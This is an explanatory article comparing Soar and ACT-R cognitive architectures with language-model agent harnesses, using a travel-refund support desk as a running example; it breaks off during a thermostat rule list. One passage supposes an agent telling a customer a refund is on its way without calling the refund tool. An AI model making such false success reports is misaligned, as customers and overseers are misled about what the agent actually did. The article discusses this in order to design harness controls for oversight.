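# Cognitive Architectures as an Alternative to Language-Model-Centred Agents: Reliability and Oversight

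## How a language-model agent and a cognitive architecture each choose an action

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a mind, implemented as software. It keeps different kinds of knowledge in separate memories and uses one standard procedure to choose what to do next. To build a robot controller or a booking assistant, a programmer adds knowledge without changing the architecture. Most AI agents in use in 2026 are instead built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A comparatively simple program passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model returns.

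Advocates of cognitive architectures argue that language-model agents lack functions that are built into the older designs, including a memory that people can inspect and a signal that the agent has run out of knowledge. They say that adding these functions would make agents more dependable and easier to oversee. Much of their argument depends on how each system gets from a situation to an action. The simple case of a customer who wants a refund shows most of the difference.

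### The model and the harness

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text goes on. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls it "a machine for continuing text". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as a function, *y* = LM(*c*), where *c* is the context it receives (text, and sometimes images) and *y* is its output. The context has a maximum size, called the context window, which developers measure in tokens, or fragments of words. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop that calls it repeatedly. It can output a request to use a tool, such as a database query, but another program has to run the query.

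In this field, an agent is usually a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them over many steps to carry out a task. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a large language model for the next action and carries it out with tools. The program around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent likewise calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

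Sources disagree about what the word "harness" should cover. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reduces it to context management, a system that aims to give the model everything useful at each step and nothing misleading. Pan and colleagues give a longer list, which includes where the agent's state is stored, when validation runs, how the agent recovers from failures and when it may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives the strictest definition, with four conditions that a system must meet while the task is running. It needs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, tools for perceiving and changing an environment, and active management of what enters and leaves the context. It also needs at least one control, such as a limit or a check in ordinary code, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. On this view, a program without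 such a control is a demo. The fourth condition matters here because a fair comparison would set cognitive architectures against a harness with working controls rather than a bare model in a loop.

The harness can change results a good deal even when the model stays the same. Pan and colleagues ran several harnesses with one small model, GPT-5.4 mini. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of long command-line tasks, the model solved 36.0% with a harness written in code and 57.3% when a standard coding agent received the same policy as plain-English instructions. Part of that gap probably arose because an automated method had produced the code harness for a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. On OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software, the corresponding two versions scored within a point of each other.

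### Reason, act, observe

The loop inside most of these harnesses descends from a prompting method of 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from an ordinary description of an agent. At time *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ from a set *A*, following a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which gives the probability of each action in the current context. The context is the whole history so far:

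*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

ReAct enlarges the set of actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a thought, doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation, but the harness adds it to the context, where it can influence later thoughts and actions. The model might use a thought to break a task into parts, note that a search returned nothing, or change the plan. The model therefore both thinks and acts by generating text, and each new piece of text depends on all the pieces before it.

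In the original ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, with a handful of worked examples in the prompt. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, ReAct's combination of thoughts and actions got 27.4% of answers exactly right, compared with 25.7% for actions alone and 29.4% for reasoning alone without access to Wikipedia. In a sample of runs that the researchers read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only version's failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and in one frequent pattern the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

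*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation of these gains. In its experiments, performance on tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could disrupt performance. This is a serious objection to the 2022 account of why the method worked, but it has less force against the agents of 2026, whose prompts need not contain worked examples. It still gives reason to doubt, even for these newer agents, that a thought logged just before an action produced that action.

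*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes a current version of the loop in the company's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the permissions and working environment, and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) divides a similar loop into six phases: initialization, context building, the model call, "decide", collecting the tool's result, and a check for overflow, which shortens the context if it has grown past a threshold. The name "decide" is a little misleading, because the choice of what to do happens earlier, inside the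 model call. In the "decide" phase, the harness only sorts the output into "deliver" or "use a tool".

### The refund in a language-model agent

Suppose a travel company runs such an agent on its support desk. A customer writes that the company charged them twice for a hotel booking and asks for the second $240 back. Under company policy, the agent must confirm the customer's identity before it touches a booking, and a member of staff must approve any refund above $200. The developer has written both rules into the standing instructions and supplied tools to check an identity, look up bookings, request approval and issue a refund.

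The harness puts the instructions, the tool definitions and the customer's message into one prompt and calls the model. In Codex, each item in the prompt has a role that determines its priority, so a developer's rules outrank a user's requests. A support agent would work the same way. The model outputs a request to run the identity check. The harness runs the check and appends the request and the confirmation to the prompt. The context is a log that the harness adds to but never revises, so the provider can reuse earlier computation. On the second call, the model requests the bookings, and the harness appends the two identical entries it receives, each for $240.

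On the third call, the agent has to choose an action. The prompt now contains the policy, the confirmed identity and the two bookings. The model may write a thought noting that the duplicate is real and the amount is above the limit, then output a request for approval. It may instead output a call to the refund tool or a polite refusal. A capable model will usually request approval because of what it learned in training about contexts like this one. Nothing in the loop lists or compares the three options. The harness receives a single output, in the same format whichever option it contains.

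If the model does output a request to staff, the harness passes it on, appends the answer, and calls the model again. The model then calls the refund tool, the harness issues the refund, and on the last call the model writes a message to the customer. The loop stops when the output contains a message and no tool call, so its ending also depends on the model. A model could write that the refund is on its way without having called the refund tool, and the loop as described would accept this. De Macedo gives such false reports of success as the reason for building controls into the harness, and regards an instruction not to make them as the weakest control available.

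Ordinary code can close part of the gap. Claude Code, for example, has permission rules that allow a tool call, deny it or require a person's approval, depending on the tool's name and arguments. It also has hooks, which are pieces of code that run at fixed points in the loop rather than "at the model's discretion", in the words of Anthropic's glossary. A similar rule on the refund tool would hold any call above $200 for a person's approval, whatever the model had concluded. But such a rule applies only after the model has chosen to call the tool. It can stop a wrongful refund but not a wrongful refusal, because the model can refuse a customer without calling a tool.

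### Newell's project and the Common Model

Cognitive architectures, the main alternative, come from psychology. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complained that psychologists had produced many small theories, each for one type of experiment. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he argued that they should look for a single set of mechanisms to explain all the experiments. His candidate was Soar, which dates from the early 1980s and is still under development at the University of Michigan and elsewhere. Following Newell, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) defines a cognitive architecture as "a software implementation of a general theory of intelligence". It is the infrastructure that learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge, and it is the same for every task.

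ACT-R, whose developers aim mainly to model human behaviour, and the newer Sigma share much of Soar's structure. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out this overlap as the Common Model of Cognition. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the model as an evolving consensus about what an architecture for humanlike cognition must contain. The model is abstract, leaves out whatever the community has not agreed on, and adds sixteen assumptions about how the parts work.

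In a cognitive architecture, working memory holds the agent's current goal, its picture of the situation and its intermediate results. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act, and declarative memory holds facts. Perception feeds working memory, and a motor module carries out commands. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) summarises the cycle that connects these parts. Procedural memory tests the contents of working memory and selects a single action. The action changes working memory, perhaps by starting a retrieval or a movement, and the cycle begins again. In models of human behaviour, each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Planning and language have no modules of their own, so they must arise from long sequences of cycles.

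Soar goes further than the consensus by dividing declarative memory into semantic memory, for facts, and episodic memory, for what has happened to the agent. Laird and colleagues would like the Common Model to adopt this division. The CoALA framework has since brought the same terms into writing on language-model agents.

### The refund in Soar

Soar's working memory stores everything as triples of an object, an attribute and a value. For example, request-1 has the amount 240, request-1 has the reason "duplicate", and customer-1 has the identity status "unconfirmed". Procedural memory consists of production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match working memory. Soar fires all matching rules in parallel, whereas many rule-based systems select one. Soar selects among operators instead, which are candidate actions or reasoning steps, such as checking an identity.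 Separate rules propose an operator, evaluate it against other candidates and apply it once Soar has selected it, so a developer can change how the agent ranks its options without changing the rules that carry them out.

Each pass through Soar's decision cycle begins with input, when new information from perception or from memory retrievals enters working memory. The refund request arrives here. (How a customer's sentence turns into triples is a large question, and the example simply assumes that it has happened.)

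Next comes elaboration, in which some rules draw conclusions from what is already present. One marks any refund request above $200 as over the limit, so that other rules can test for the mark instead of repeating the comparison. Other rules propose operators. Because the customer's identity is unconfirmed, one rule proposes check-identity. The rules that propose everything else, from looking up the booking to issuing the refund, require a confirmed identity, so they do not fire. If there were several candidates, evaluation rules would compare them. Rules fire in waves until none adds or retracts anything.

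Then a fixed decision procedure selects an operator. Check-identity is the only candidate, so it becomes the current operator. In the application phase, the rules that implement check-identity fire and write a command into an output buffer. In the output phase, Soar sends the command to the company's identity system, and the cycle starts over.

Soar keeps conclusions and proposals only as long as the conditions behind them hold. When the confirmation arrives, the identity is no longer unconfirmed, so Soar withdraws the proposal of check-identity without needing a rule to remove it. But the changes made by applying an operator persist until something explicitly undoes them. Soar looks up the bookings in the same way as it checked the identity, which leaves the two identical entries in working memory.

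### What happens when two options tie

At this point two proposal rules match. One proposes ask-for-approval for any request over the limit, and the other proposes decline for any request the agent cannot grant on its own authority. Different people may have written them, a year apart, and nobody has written a rule that ranks one above the other.

Soar's decision procedure uses preferences, which are statements about candidates that rules have put into a separate preference memory. According to the Soar manual, it processes them in eight steps. It first looks for an operator that a rule requires. It then collects all the acceptable candidates and removes those that a rule prohibits, then those that a rule rejects, then those that are worse than another candidate. If any of the remaining candidates have a "best" preference, it keeps only those. It then discards any marked "worst", as long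 as others remain. Finally, it checks whether the remaining candidates are indifferent, meaning that a rule has declared that the choice between them does not matter. Ask-for-approval and decline both remain after every filter, and no rule has declared them indifferent, so the result is a tie. A tie is one form of impasse, the state Soar enters when its knowledge does not determine what to do next.

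If somebody had marked the two operators as indifferent, Soar would by default have picked one at random, with no impasse. That is harmless in the manual's example, where the choice is which block to move first. A developer whose agent keeps stopping at ties may be tempted to mark operators as indifferent to avoid them, but here that would make the agent refuse about half the customers with a valid claim.

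Soar responds to the impasse by creating a substate, a new state in working memory that links to the original state and describes the impasse, including the operators that tied. The agent works on the tie in the substate with the same cycle and memories it uses for everything else. It can access all of the original state but cannot act on the world directly, because perception and motor commands must go through the top state. In the refund case, a rule that responds to ties proposes an operator for consulting the policy. Applying this operator places a cue, which is a partial description of the fact wanted, in the semantic memory buffer. Semantic memory returns the best match, which is that the company refunds duplicate bookings in full but requires staff approval above $200. Another rule matches this fact against the tied operators and creates a preference that ranks ask-for-approval as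 better than decline.

That preference concerns the original state, so Soar treats it as the result of the substate. At the next decision, Soar drops decline as the worse candidate and selects ask-for-approval. The substate is removed, along with everything in it that was not a result. If learning is on, a process called chunking also turns the episode into a new rule, which can prevent the same tie from arising again. The request goes to a member of staff, and the conditions of the rule that proposes issue-refund are all met only once the approval comes back as input.

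Reading a policy is only one way to settle a tie. An agent can also try out each operator on an internal copy of the situation and compare the outcomes, which is how look-ahead planning arises in Soar, or it can ask an outside agent for advice. Deliberation takes time, and a program may watch the clock and settle for a poorer choice when time is short. If the substate lacks knowledge too, a second impasse opens a second substate beneath it, and so on down. Laird distinguishes three types of impasse, and the refund desk could produce any of them:

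- In a state no-change impasse no rule proposes an operator. The customer asks to turn the refund into a gift voucher, and nobody has written a rule about vouchers.
- An operator tie or conflict is the case just described, or its contradictory cousin, in which one rule ranks approval above refusal and another ranks refusal above approval.
- In an operator no-change impasse the same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next. The agent may not know how to carry it out, for instance because the customer's card has expired. Or the action may simply be slow, like the identity check, and then the usual response is to wait.

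The manual's more detailed treatment gives a slightly different count and adds constraint failure, which occurs when rules both require and prohibit the same operator, or require two operators at once. Adding more preferences cannot resolve it, so one of the conflicting preferences has to be removed.

The world may change while Soar is trying to resolve the impasse. If the hotel refunds the customer directly and the booking system withdraws the duplicate, the proposals lose their support and the impasse ends. In earlier versions of Soar, a persistent conclusion inside a substate could outlive the facts that justified it. The manual gives the example of a robot that decides to travel a long way partly because its power reserves are full, and carries on as if they were still full after they have failed. Programmers had to foresee every such dependency, and because they missed some, their agents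 were brittle and failed in ways that were hard to understand or reproduce. Soar now records which facts from higher states each persistent conclusion depends on, and discards the substate when one of those facts changes. Separate memories and explicit rules had not been enough to keep the agent's beliefs up to date, so Soar's developers added this mechanism after the failures showed it was needed.

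### ACT-R's smaller choice

ACT-R uses less machinery than Soar to choose an action. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, calls the organisation of working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference between the two. Soar's working memory can grow without limit, while ACT-R's is a fixed set of buffers, with separate ones for the goal, intermediate results, the latest retrieval from declarative memory, perception and movement. Each buffer holds one chunk, a named bundle of slots and values, and rules can test only the buffers. An agent that needs more information than the buffers can hold must store it in declarative memory and retrieve it later. What it retrieves depends partly on activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the agent has used an item. Developers of practical ACT-R agents often add buffers for the task.

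ACT-R chooses an action by selecting a single production rule, whereas Soar divides the process into proposal, evaluation and application. When several rules match the buffers, ACT-R picks one by combining the degree of match with the rule's utility, a number that it adjusts from experience. After each reward, it updates the utilities of all the rules that have fired since the previous one. So if one matching rule is for requesting approval and another is for declining, ACT-R compares them on this basis and fires one. It does not stop for lack of a ranking, as Soar did, and it has no substate in which to read the policy. A developer can still write rules that retrieve the policy first, but the architecture does not trigger that retrieval itself. If the agent is rewarded for closing cases quickly, the utility of the rule for declining could gradually rise without any buffer showing the change.

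In this respect ACT-R is closer to a language-model agent than Soar is, because ACT-R and the language-model agent both choose actions using learned quantities. But a developer can look up a utility in ACT-R, since it belongs to one named rule, whereas a language model's tendency to refuse is spread over billions of parameters.

### What each loop fixes in advance

The language-model loop fixes the order of events, what goes into the context, which tools exist and which calls need a person's permission. The model determines which options come up, how they compare, whether there is enough information to choose between them and when the task is finished. A good model can handle these things well. It may write out both options, identify its uncertainty, look up the policy with a tool and refer the question to a supervisor, producing a log that looks much like a Soar substate. However, Soar opens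 a substate whenever the preferences fail to settle a choice, whereas a language model deliberates when its training makes deliberation the likely continuation. If its probabilities are 55% for asking and 45% for declining, it still outputs one of the two, and nothing records how close the choice was unless somebody has built the harness to check for it.

According to its manual, the Soar architecture cannot solve any problem on its own. The approval limit in the example holds because someone made approval a condition of the rule that proposes a refund. Without that condition, Soar would pay out $240 every time. An impasse shows that knowledge is missing or contradictory, not that it is mistaken. If a rule ranked declining above asking for approval, there would be no tie and no substate, and Soar would keep refusing customers.

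The fixed part does offer a small set of statements with a guaranteed effect. Soar cannot select a prohibited operator, however many other rules favour it. Soar can also learn from reward by adjusting numerical preferences, but it uses these only when the other preferences leave the choice open. Laird points out that an agent can therefore learn from experience without relying on what it has learned to keep it out of dangerous situations. On the refund desk, a developer could let the agent learn whether to look up the booking or the payment record first, while preventing learning from affecting the approval rule. A language-model agent's standing instructions have no guaranteed effect, because they are part of the text in its context and their weight relative to the rest depends on training.

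Harness designers disagree about which way to move this boundary. De Macedo wants the sensitive steps in ordinary code. Pan and colleagues moved much of the policy in existing harnesses from code into English, in one case replacing about 60,000 tokens of program material with a 2,900-token document. They kept tests, parsers and sandboxes in code because exact behaviour matters there. The short document helps oversight because a supervisor with no programming experience could read it and object to it. But a model has to interpret the document on each run, so the policy takes effect only to the extent that the model follows it.

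The example favours Soar by assuming that the customer's message has already been converted into triples. Laird describes Soar agents that parse instructions with rules and look up the meaning of each word in semantic memory, which is practical for short commands to a robot. But customers write things like "you took the money for Lisbon twice and I never even went". Before the approval rule can apply, something has to recognise a duplicate booking in that sentence, and possibly a cancellation. A language model does this without anyone having written rules for it.

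## Testing the claim that language-model agents lack memory, planning and self-monitoring

The language-model agent on the refund desk had a kind of memory, because its log held the policy, the identity check and both bookings. It may also have planned, if the model wrote out its steps before taking them. So the claim that such agents lack memory, planning and self-monitoring can't be true in every sense, and people use it to mean at least three different things.

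- The bare-model claim is about the language model on its own: it keeps nothing from one call to the next, makes no plans and does not check its work.
- The missing-function claim is about the whole agent: memory, planning and self-monitoring are still absent once a harness surrounds the model.
- The coupling claim grants that agents have all three functions but denies that the functions govern one another. A checker may find that a plan has failed, for example, while nothing obliges the planner to drop it.

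The claim that a bare model lacks memory is correct, because only the harness carries anything over between calls. A developer could test the claims about planning and self-monitoring by giving the model a problem in a single call, without tools, and seeing whether it works out a sensible order of steps or catches its own mistakes. But the results matter little to someone choosing an agent, because an agent always comes with a harness.

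If an agent finishes tasks in which it has to carry results forward, order its steps and repair its own errors, it has memory, planning and self-monitoring somewhere, so behaviour can refute the claim that these functions are missing. The claim that the functions are not coupled requires looking at the software, because two agents that act alike may differ inside. Finding a rule by which the output of one function changes what another can do would refute it. Advocates of cognitive architectures usually want to conclude further that agents fail *because* the couplings are missing, and showing that requires an experiment.

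Writing on the subject often fails to separate these claims. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, sort the gaps into five groups: persistent state, goal-directed autonomy, self-monitoring and control, interaction with the environment, and learning. They describe many of the underlying functions as "weakly developed or entirely absent" in current systems. They also complain that memory remains largely external to the model, which is a fair description of the bare model but a weak objection to an agent. Soar's semantic memory is also separate from the rules that query it, and its advocates consider this an advantage. Akinrele and colleagues make a better point about revising beliefs. They cite Belief-R, a benchmark on which many models struggled to update a conclusion when new information arrived, and models that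 adapted more readily tended to be less stable. The survey is a narrative synthesis, so it collects recurring complaints without estimating how many working agents each one applies to.

### Evidence from long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve for each model. In its simplest form the curve is

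P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If β were 1, it would be a quarter of *h*.

An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the 50% horizon of the best models of its time, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and their abilities were getting harder to measure.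 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added tasks that take people far longer and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. An agent that kept no intermediate results, did not plan its work and never noticed a mistake probably could not finish half of even the 110-minute tasks.

The earlier paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with improvements in reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is a large part of what architects want a self-monitoring component to do. Since the trend runs across successive models, training probably explains much of the improvement.

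A horizon measures how long a task takes a person, though, and an agent may finish far sooner. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent can keep pursuing a goal for several days while approvals come in and circumstances change, as the refund desk requires. An agent that succeeds half the time is also far from dependable.

The 110-minute estimate is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would put the 110-minute figure anywhere from about 48 minutes to a little over four hours. Equal multiples of the horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI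 time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A larger doubt is whether the result carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is criticising the extrapolation, so METR's direct measurements could be sound even if he is right. But METR found a similar gap in its own tests, according to Newsroom America. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models did worse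 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The claim that language-model agents lack memory, planning and self-monitoring is therefore false as a general statement. It may still be true that these functions work well where a test or compiler reveals the agent's mistakes, and much less well where nothing does. An agent that handles refunds faces both situations, because the booking system confirms that a refund went out but no program confirms that the agent understood the customer.

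### The bitter lesson

If training improves these functions so quickly, building them by hand may be wasted effort. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, methods that exploit growing amounts of computation have overtaken methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of the subject. In chess, massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, through search and learning from self-play. Statistical methods won in speech recognition, and neural networks displaced hand-designed edge detectors and shape models in computer vision.

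This pattern arises because researchers tend to work as if the available computation were constant, which makes adding their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. That helps at first, but then progress levels off, computation gets cheaper, and a more general method overtakes theirs. Sutton also concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so designers should "build in only the meta-methods" that can discover such contents. On this view, a hand-built planner that helps an agent this year will hinder next year's model.

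Architects can partly answer this by arguing that an architecture is itself a set of meta-methods. Soar's decision cycle and its response to an impasse contain nothing about refunds, and chunking adds rules that no programmer wrote.

The rules that tied on the refund desk were hand-written knowledge of the kind Sutton distrusts. The division of memory into procedural, semantic and episodic is open to the same objection, because it comes from theories of how people think.

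*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) defends cognitive templates on different grounds, arguing that cognitive science and AI have already matched many kinds of problem with suitable designs. Developers who leave agent design to automatic search, it argues, lose this knowledge and some interpretability. It adds that deep learning itself settled on a small set of building blocks, such as convolutional layers and Transformers. That is a fair point against anyone who wants no built-in structure. But those blocks survived because they kept working as models grew, and researchers have yet to show that cognitive templates do the same.

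Sutton's examples are also all about performance. The approval rule on the refund desk is there to keep a person in charge of payments above $200, and a better model doesn't remove the reason for it. The bitter lesson is therefore a strong argument against structure meant to make an agent more capable, but a much weaker one against limits and records meant for oversight. A developer who adds a planner to raise the success rate should expect to retest it with every new model.

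### Predicting gaps from recurring designs

Researchers who build cognitive architectures can look for gaps in language-model agents before any failure occurs. They borrow the idea of a design pattern from software engineering, where it means an abstract description of a solution that programmers keep arriving at. If architectures from different traditions share a function, the researchers treat it as a candidate requirement for any general agent. They describe the function without the details of any one implementation, break it into steps, and check which steps a language-model agent has. If a step is missing, they predict that adding it will help.

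Belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures represent what an agent believes, wants and has committed to doing. New input first updates the agent's beliefs and options, then the agent commits to an intention, and only then does it act. Soar similarly proposes an operator, selects it, and retracts it if the reasons for it disappear. Most current agents are built on ReAct, a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. ReAct has no separate step at which the agent makes a commitment, and so no rule for reconsidering one. The comparison predicts that ReAct would do better with a commitment step and a rule for reconsidering commitments.

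Through chunking, Soar turns the result of slow reasoning into a rule for next time. The second prediction is that agents without this function will work through a familiar problem afresh each time, as many language-model agents do. The method can also reveal that a function is only partly present. Generative Agents, a simulated village whose inhabitants run on a language model, stores each character's experiences and retrieves them automatically, but a character can't deliberately search its own past.

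The predictions assume that architectures share a function because reliable agents need it, but they may share it because their designers drew on the same psychology. Checking an agent against a list of components also doesn't establish whether a component with the right name does anything.

### How much agents have already taken over

Fan and Lan (2026) addressed the problem of names in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*. They compared ten families of historical architecture with eight general frameworks for building agents and 42 more specialised systems, using a cut-off date of 26 July 2026. For each mechanism, they asked what state it uses, what controls it, what triggers it, what persists afterwards, what counts as failure, what it learns and what resources it governs. They then graded how deeply modern systems implement it.

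| Level | What the system must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | A component called "reflection" |
| D1 | An operation that other software can call | A memory interface |
| D2 | Explicit stored state and components | A stored record of an intention |
| D3 | A trigger that carries out the control action by itself | KnowNo, which asks for help when it is uncertain |
| D4 | Outcomes that change how the system makes such choices later | AgeMem, which learns how to manage its memory |

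In Fan and Lan's notation, the language model produces a proposal *p*. A governor *G*, outside the model, takes the proposal and the agent's stored state *x* and selects an authorised action, *a* = *G*(*x*, *p*). At D3 the mechanism has this kind of control over what happens next. At D4 the observed outcome *o* also updates the settings θ that guide later choices, so that θ′ = *L*(θ, *x*, *a*, *o*). They found that developers using many current frameworks leave *G* implicit in application code or use another model call in its place.

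Resembling a mechanism in a cognitive architecture is not enough to earn the same grade. A checkpoint that lets an agent resume after a crash reaches D2 because it stores the state. It would match Soar's impasse at D3 only if a particular type of failure opened a bounded subproblem that returned a result to the main task. A guardrail that blocks a bad action has authority, but it counts as self-monitoring in the architects' sense only if it also diagnoses why the agent's method failed and can replace that method.

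Even so, modern systems have many of the mechanisms found in the older architectures. For six of the ten historical families, including ACT-R and Soar, at least one modern system reached D4 on some mechanism. Three more families reached D3. Only Hearsay-II, an early system whose components worked on a shared "blackboard" of partial solutions, stopped at D2. PALADIN chooses a recovery according to the type of tool error, and Shepherd can return to an earlier point in a run and branch from there. It seems that most of these systems' mechanisms were developed independently, not copied from an older architecture. A high grade applies only to one mechanism in one system, often a research prototype, so the agents a company can buy may not have that mechanism.

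Fan and Lan then looked for combinations of existing parts that no reviewed system had joined, and for each candidate they set a condition under which they would reject it. They found six candidates and rejected one almost immediately. It concerned skills, which are stored procedures that an agent can reuse, and GraSP, one of the 42 systems, already had the whole combination. GraSP estimates its confidence in the skills it has retrieved and falls back on ReAct when confidence is low. Otherwise it arranges the skills in a graph with conditions before and after each step, verifies every step, attempts a limited number of repairs, and replans if they fail.

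Five couplings remained:

- ACT-R ties the availability of a memory and the time needed to retrieve it to the memory's activation, and learns the usefulness of actions alongside. Modern systems learn which memories to keep, but none weighs activation, retrieval time, cost and value to the next action together.
- Soar joins impasse, substate and chunking in a single chain. Modern systems diagnose failures, branch and learn from experience, but in separate pieces.
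- In LIDA, an architecture based on a theory of attention, pieces of content compete for a small workspace, the system broadcasts the winner to all its parts, and the outcome affects later competitions. Global Workspace Agents selects and broadcasts content but does not learn from outcomes what to admit.
- A lasting intention would stay in force until a stated condition released it, while a diagnosis could replace a failing method without changing the goal. Existing systems handle commitment within particular domains, or revise their methods between trials rather than during a run.
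- One calibrated estimate of uncertainty would follow a proposal through memory, planning and action, and would determine how much checking it gets and when the agent should stop. Existing systems use uncertainty at single points, such as the decision to ask for help.

These findings support a limited form of the coupling claim. Fan and Lan suggest that the gaps persist because different teams build the memory, the scheduler and the checker as replaceable parts, and a memory policy can't interrupt a scheduler unless the two share state and a rule about which has priority. Agents also store plans and lessons as ordinary text, whose meaning depends on how a later model call reads it. And researchers can write a successful paper on memory by measuring retrieval alone, so they have little reason to test how the parts work together.

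A single coder assigned all the grades, and Fan and Lan call them provisional until a second person has recoded them. Different grades could produce a different list of gaps. "Missing" means missing from the systems they reviewed, which do not include Codex or Claude Code. They do not claim that the five couplings would improve performance, and they acknowledge that a mechanism designed to model human thought may only add overhead to a working agent.

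### Testing one function at a time

Finding out whether a missing function causes a failure takes a controlled comparison. Suppose that staff on the refund desk take two days to approve a request, and that the agent sometimes closes the case without paying after the approval arrives. An architect would suspect that it has no lasting intention. A developer can test this by running four versions on the same cases:

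1. the existing agent;
2. the existing agent with one added instruction, to complete every approved refund;
3. an agent whose harness stores the intention "refund booking 2" and copies it into every prompt;
4. an agent with the same stored intention and a governor that keeps the case open until the refund goes out, staff refuse it or the customer withdraws.

The model, the tools, the rest of the prompt and the budget must stay the same throughout. The budget is easy to overlook. When a governor sends the agent back to work, the agent gets extra model calls, and the existing agent might improve just as much if it had them too.

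If the added instruction works as well as the governor, the agent needed a clearer prompt, not a new architecture. If storing the intention is enough, the problem was memory. If the failures stop only when the governor can hold the case open, the evidence favours the coupling claim, because the agent had the information but nothing made it act on it. Fan and Lan also recommend three separate removals: the stored state, the mechanism's authority (keeping its logging), and its learning (keeping everything else). Removing a function also shows whether it is still needed after a change of model.

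A language model's results vary from run to run, so a handful of cases is weak evidence. A developer needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. It is best to choose the number of runs, the definition of a failure and the smallest worthwhile improvement before starting.

Some functions may help only in pairs. A recovery routine might lead the agent away from its original goal unless a stored intention keeps it on that goal, and testing either function alone would miss this. Tests should therefore cover all four combinations: neither function, each by itself, and both. They should also include cases in which the agent should give up the commitment. If the hotel has already refunded the customer directly, an agent that still finishes the job will pay the $240 a second time.

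## Deciding where the language model sits in the design

In all four versions of the refund agent in the proposed test, the language model chooses every action. A developer could instead leave the model out, let a rule-based agent consult it when no rule applies, or have it write the rules before the agent goes into service. These designs differ in how much people must write by hand and in what could stop a mistaken output from affecting the customer's money.

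### Hand-written rules and no language model

Without a language model, people have to write down or teach everything the agent knows. A thermostat is about the smallest example. Newell and Herbert Simon described one in 1972 with four production rules, as Sumers, Yao and colleagues recount in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023):

- If the temperature is above 70° and below 72°, stop.
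- If it is below 32°, call for repairs and turn on an electric heater.
- If it is below 70° and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
- If it is above 72° and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

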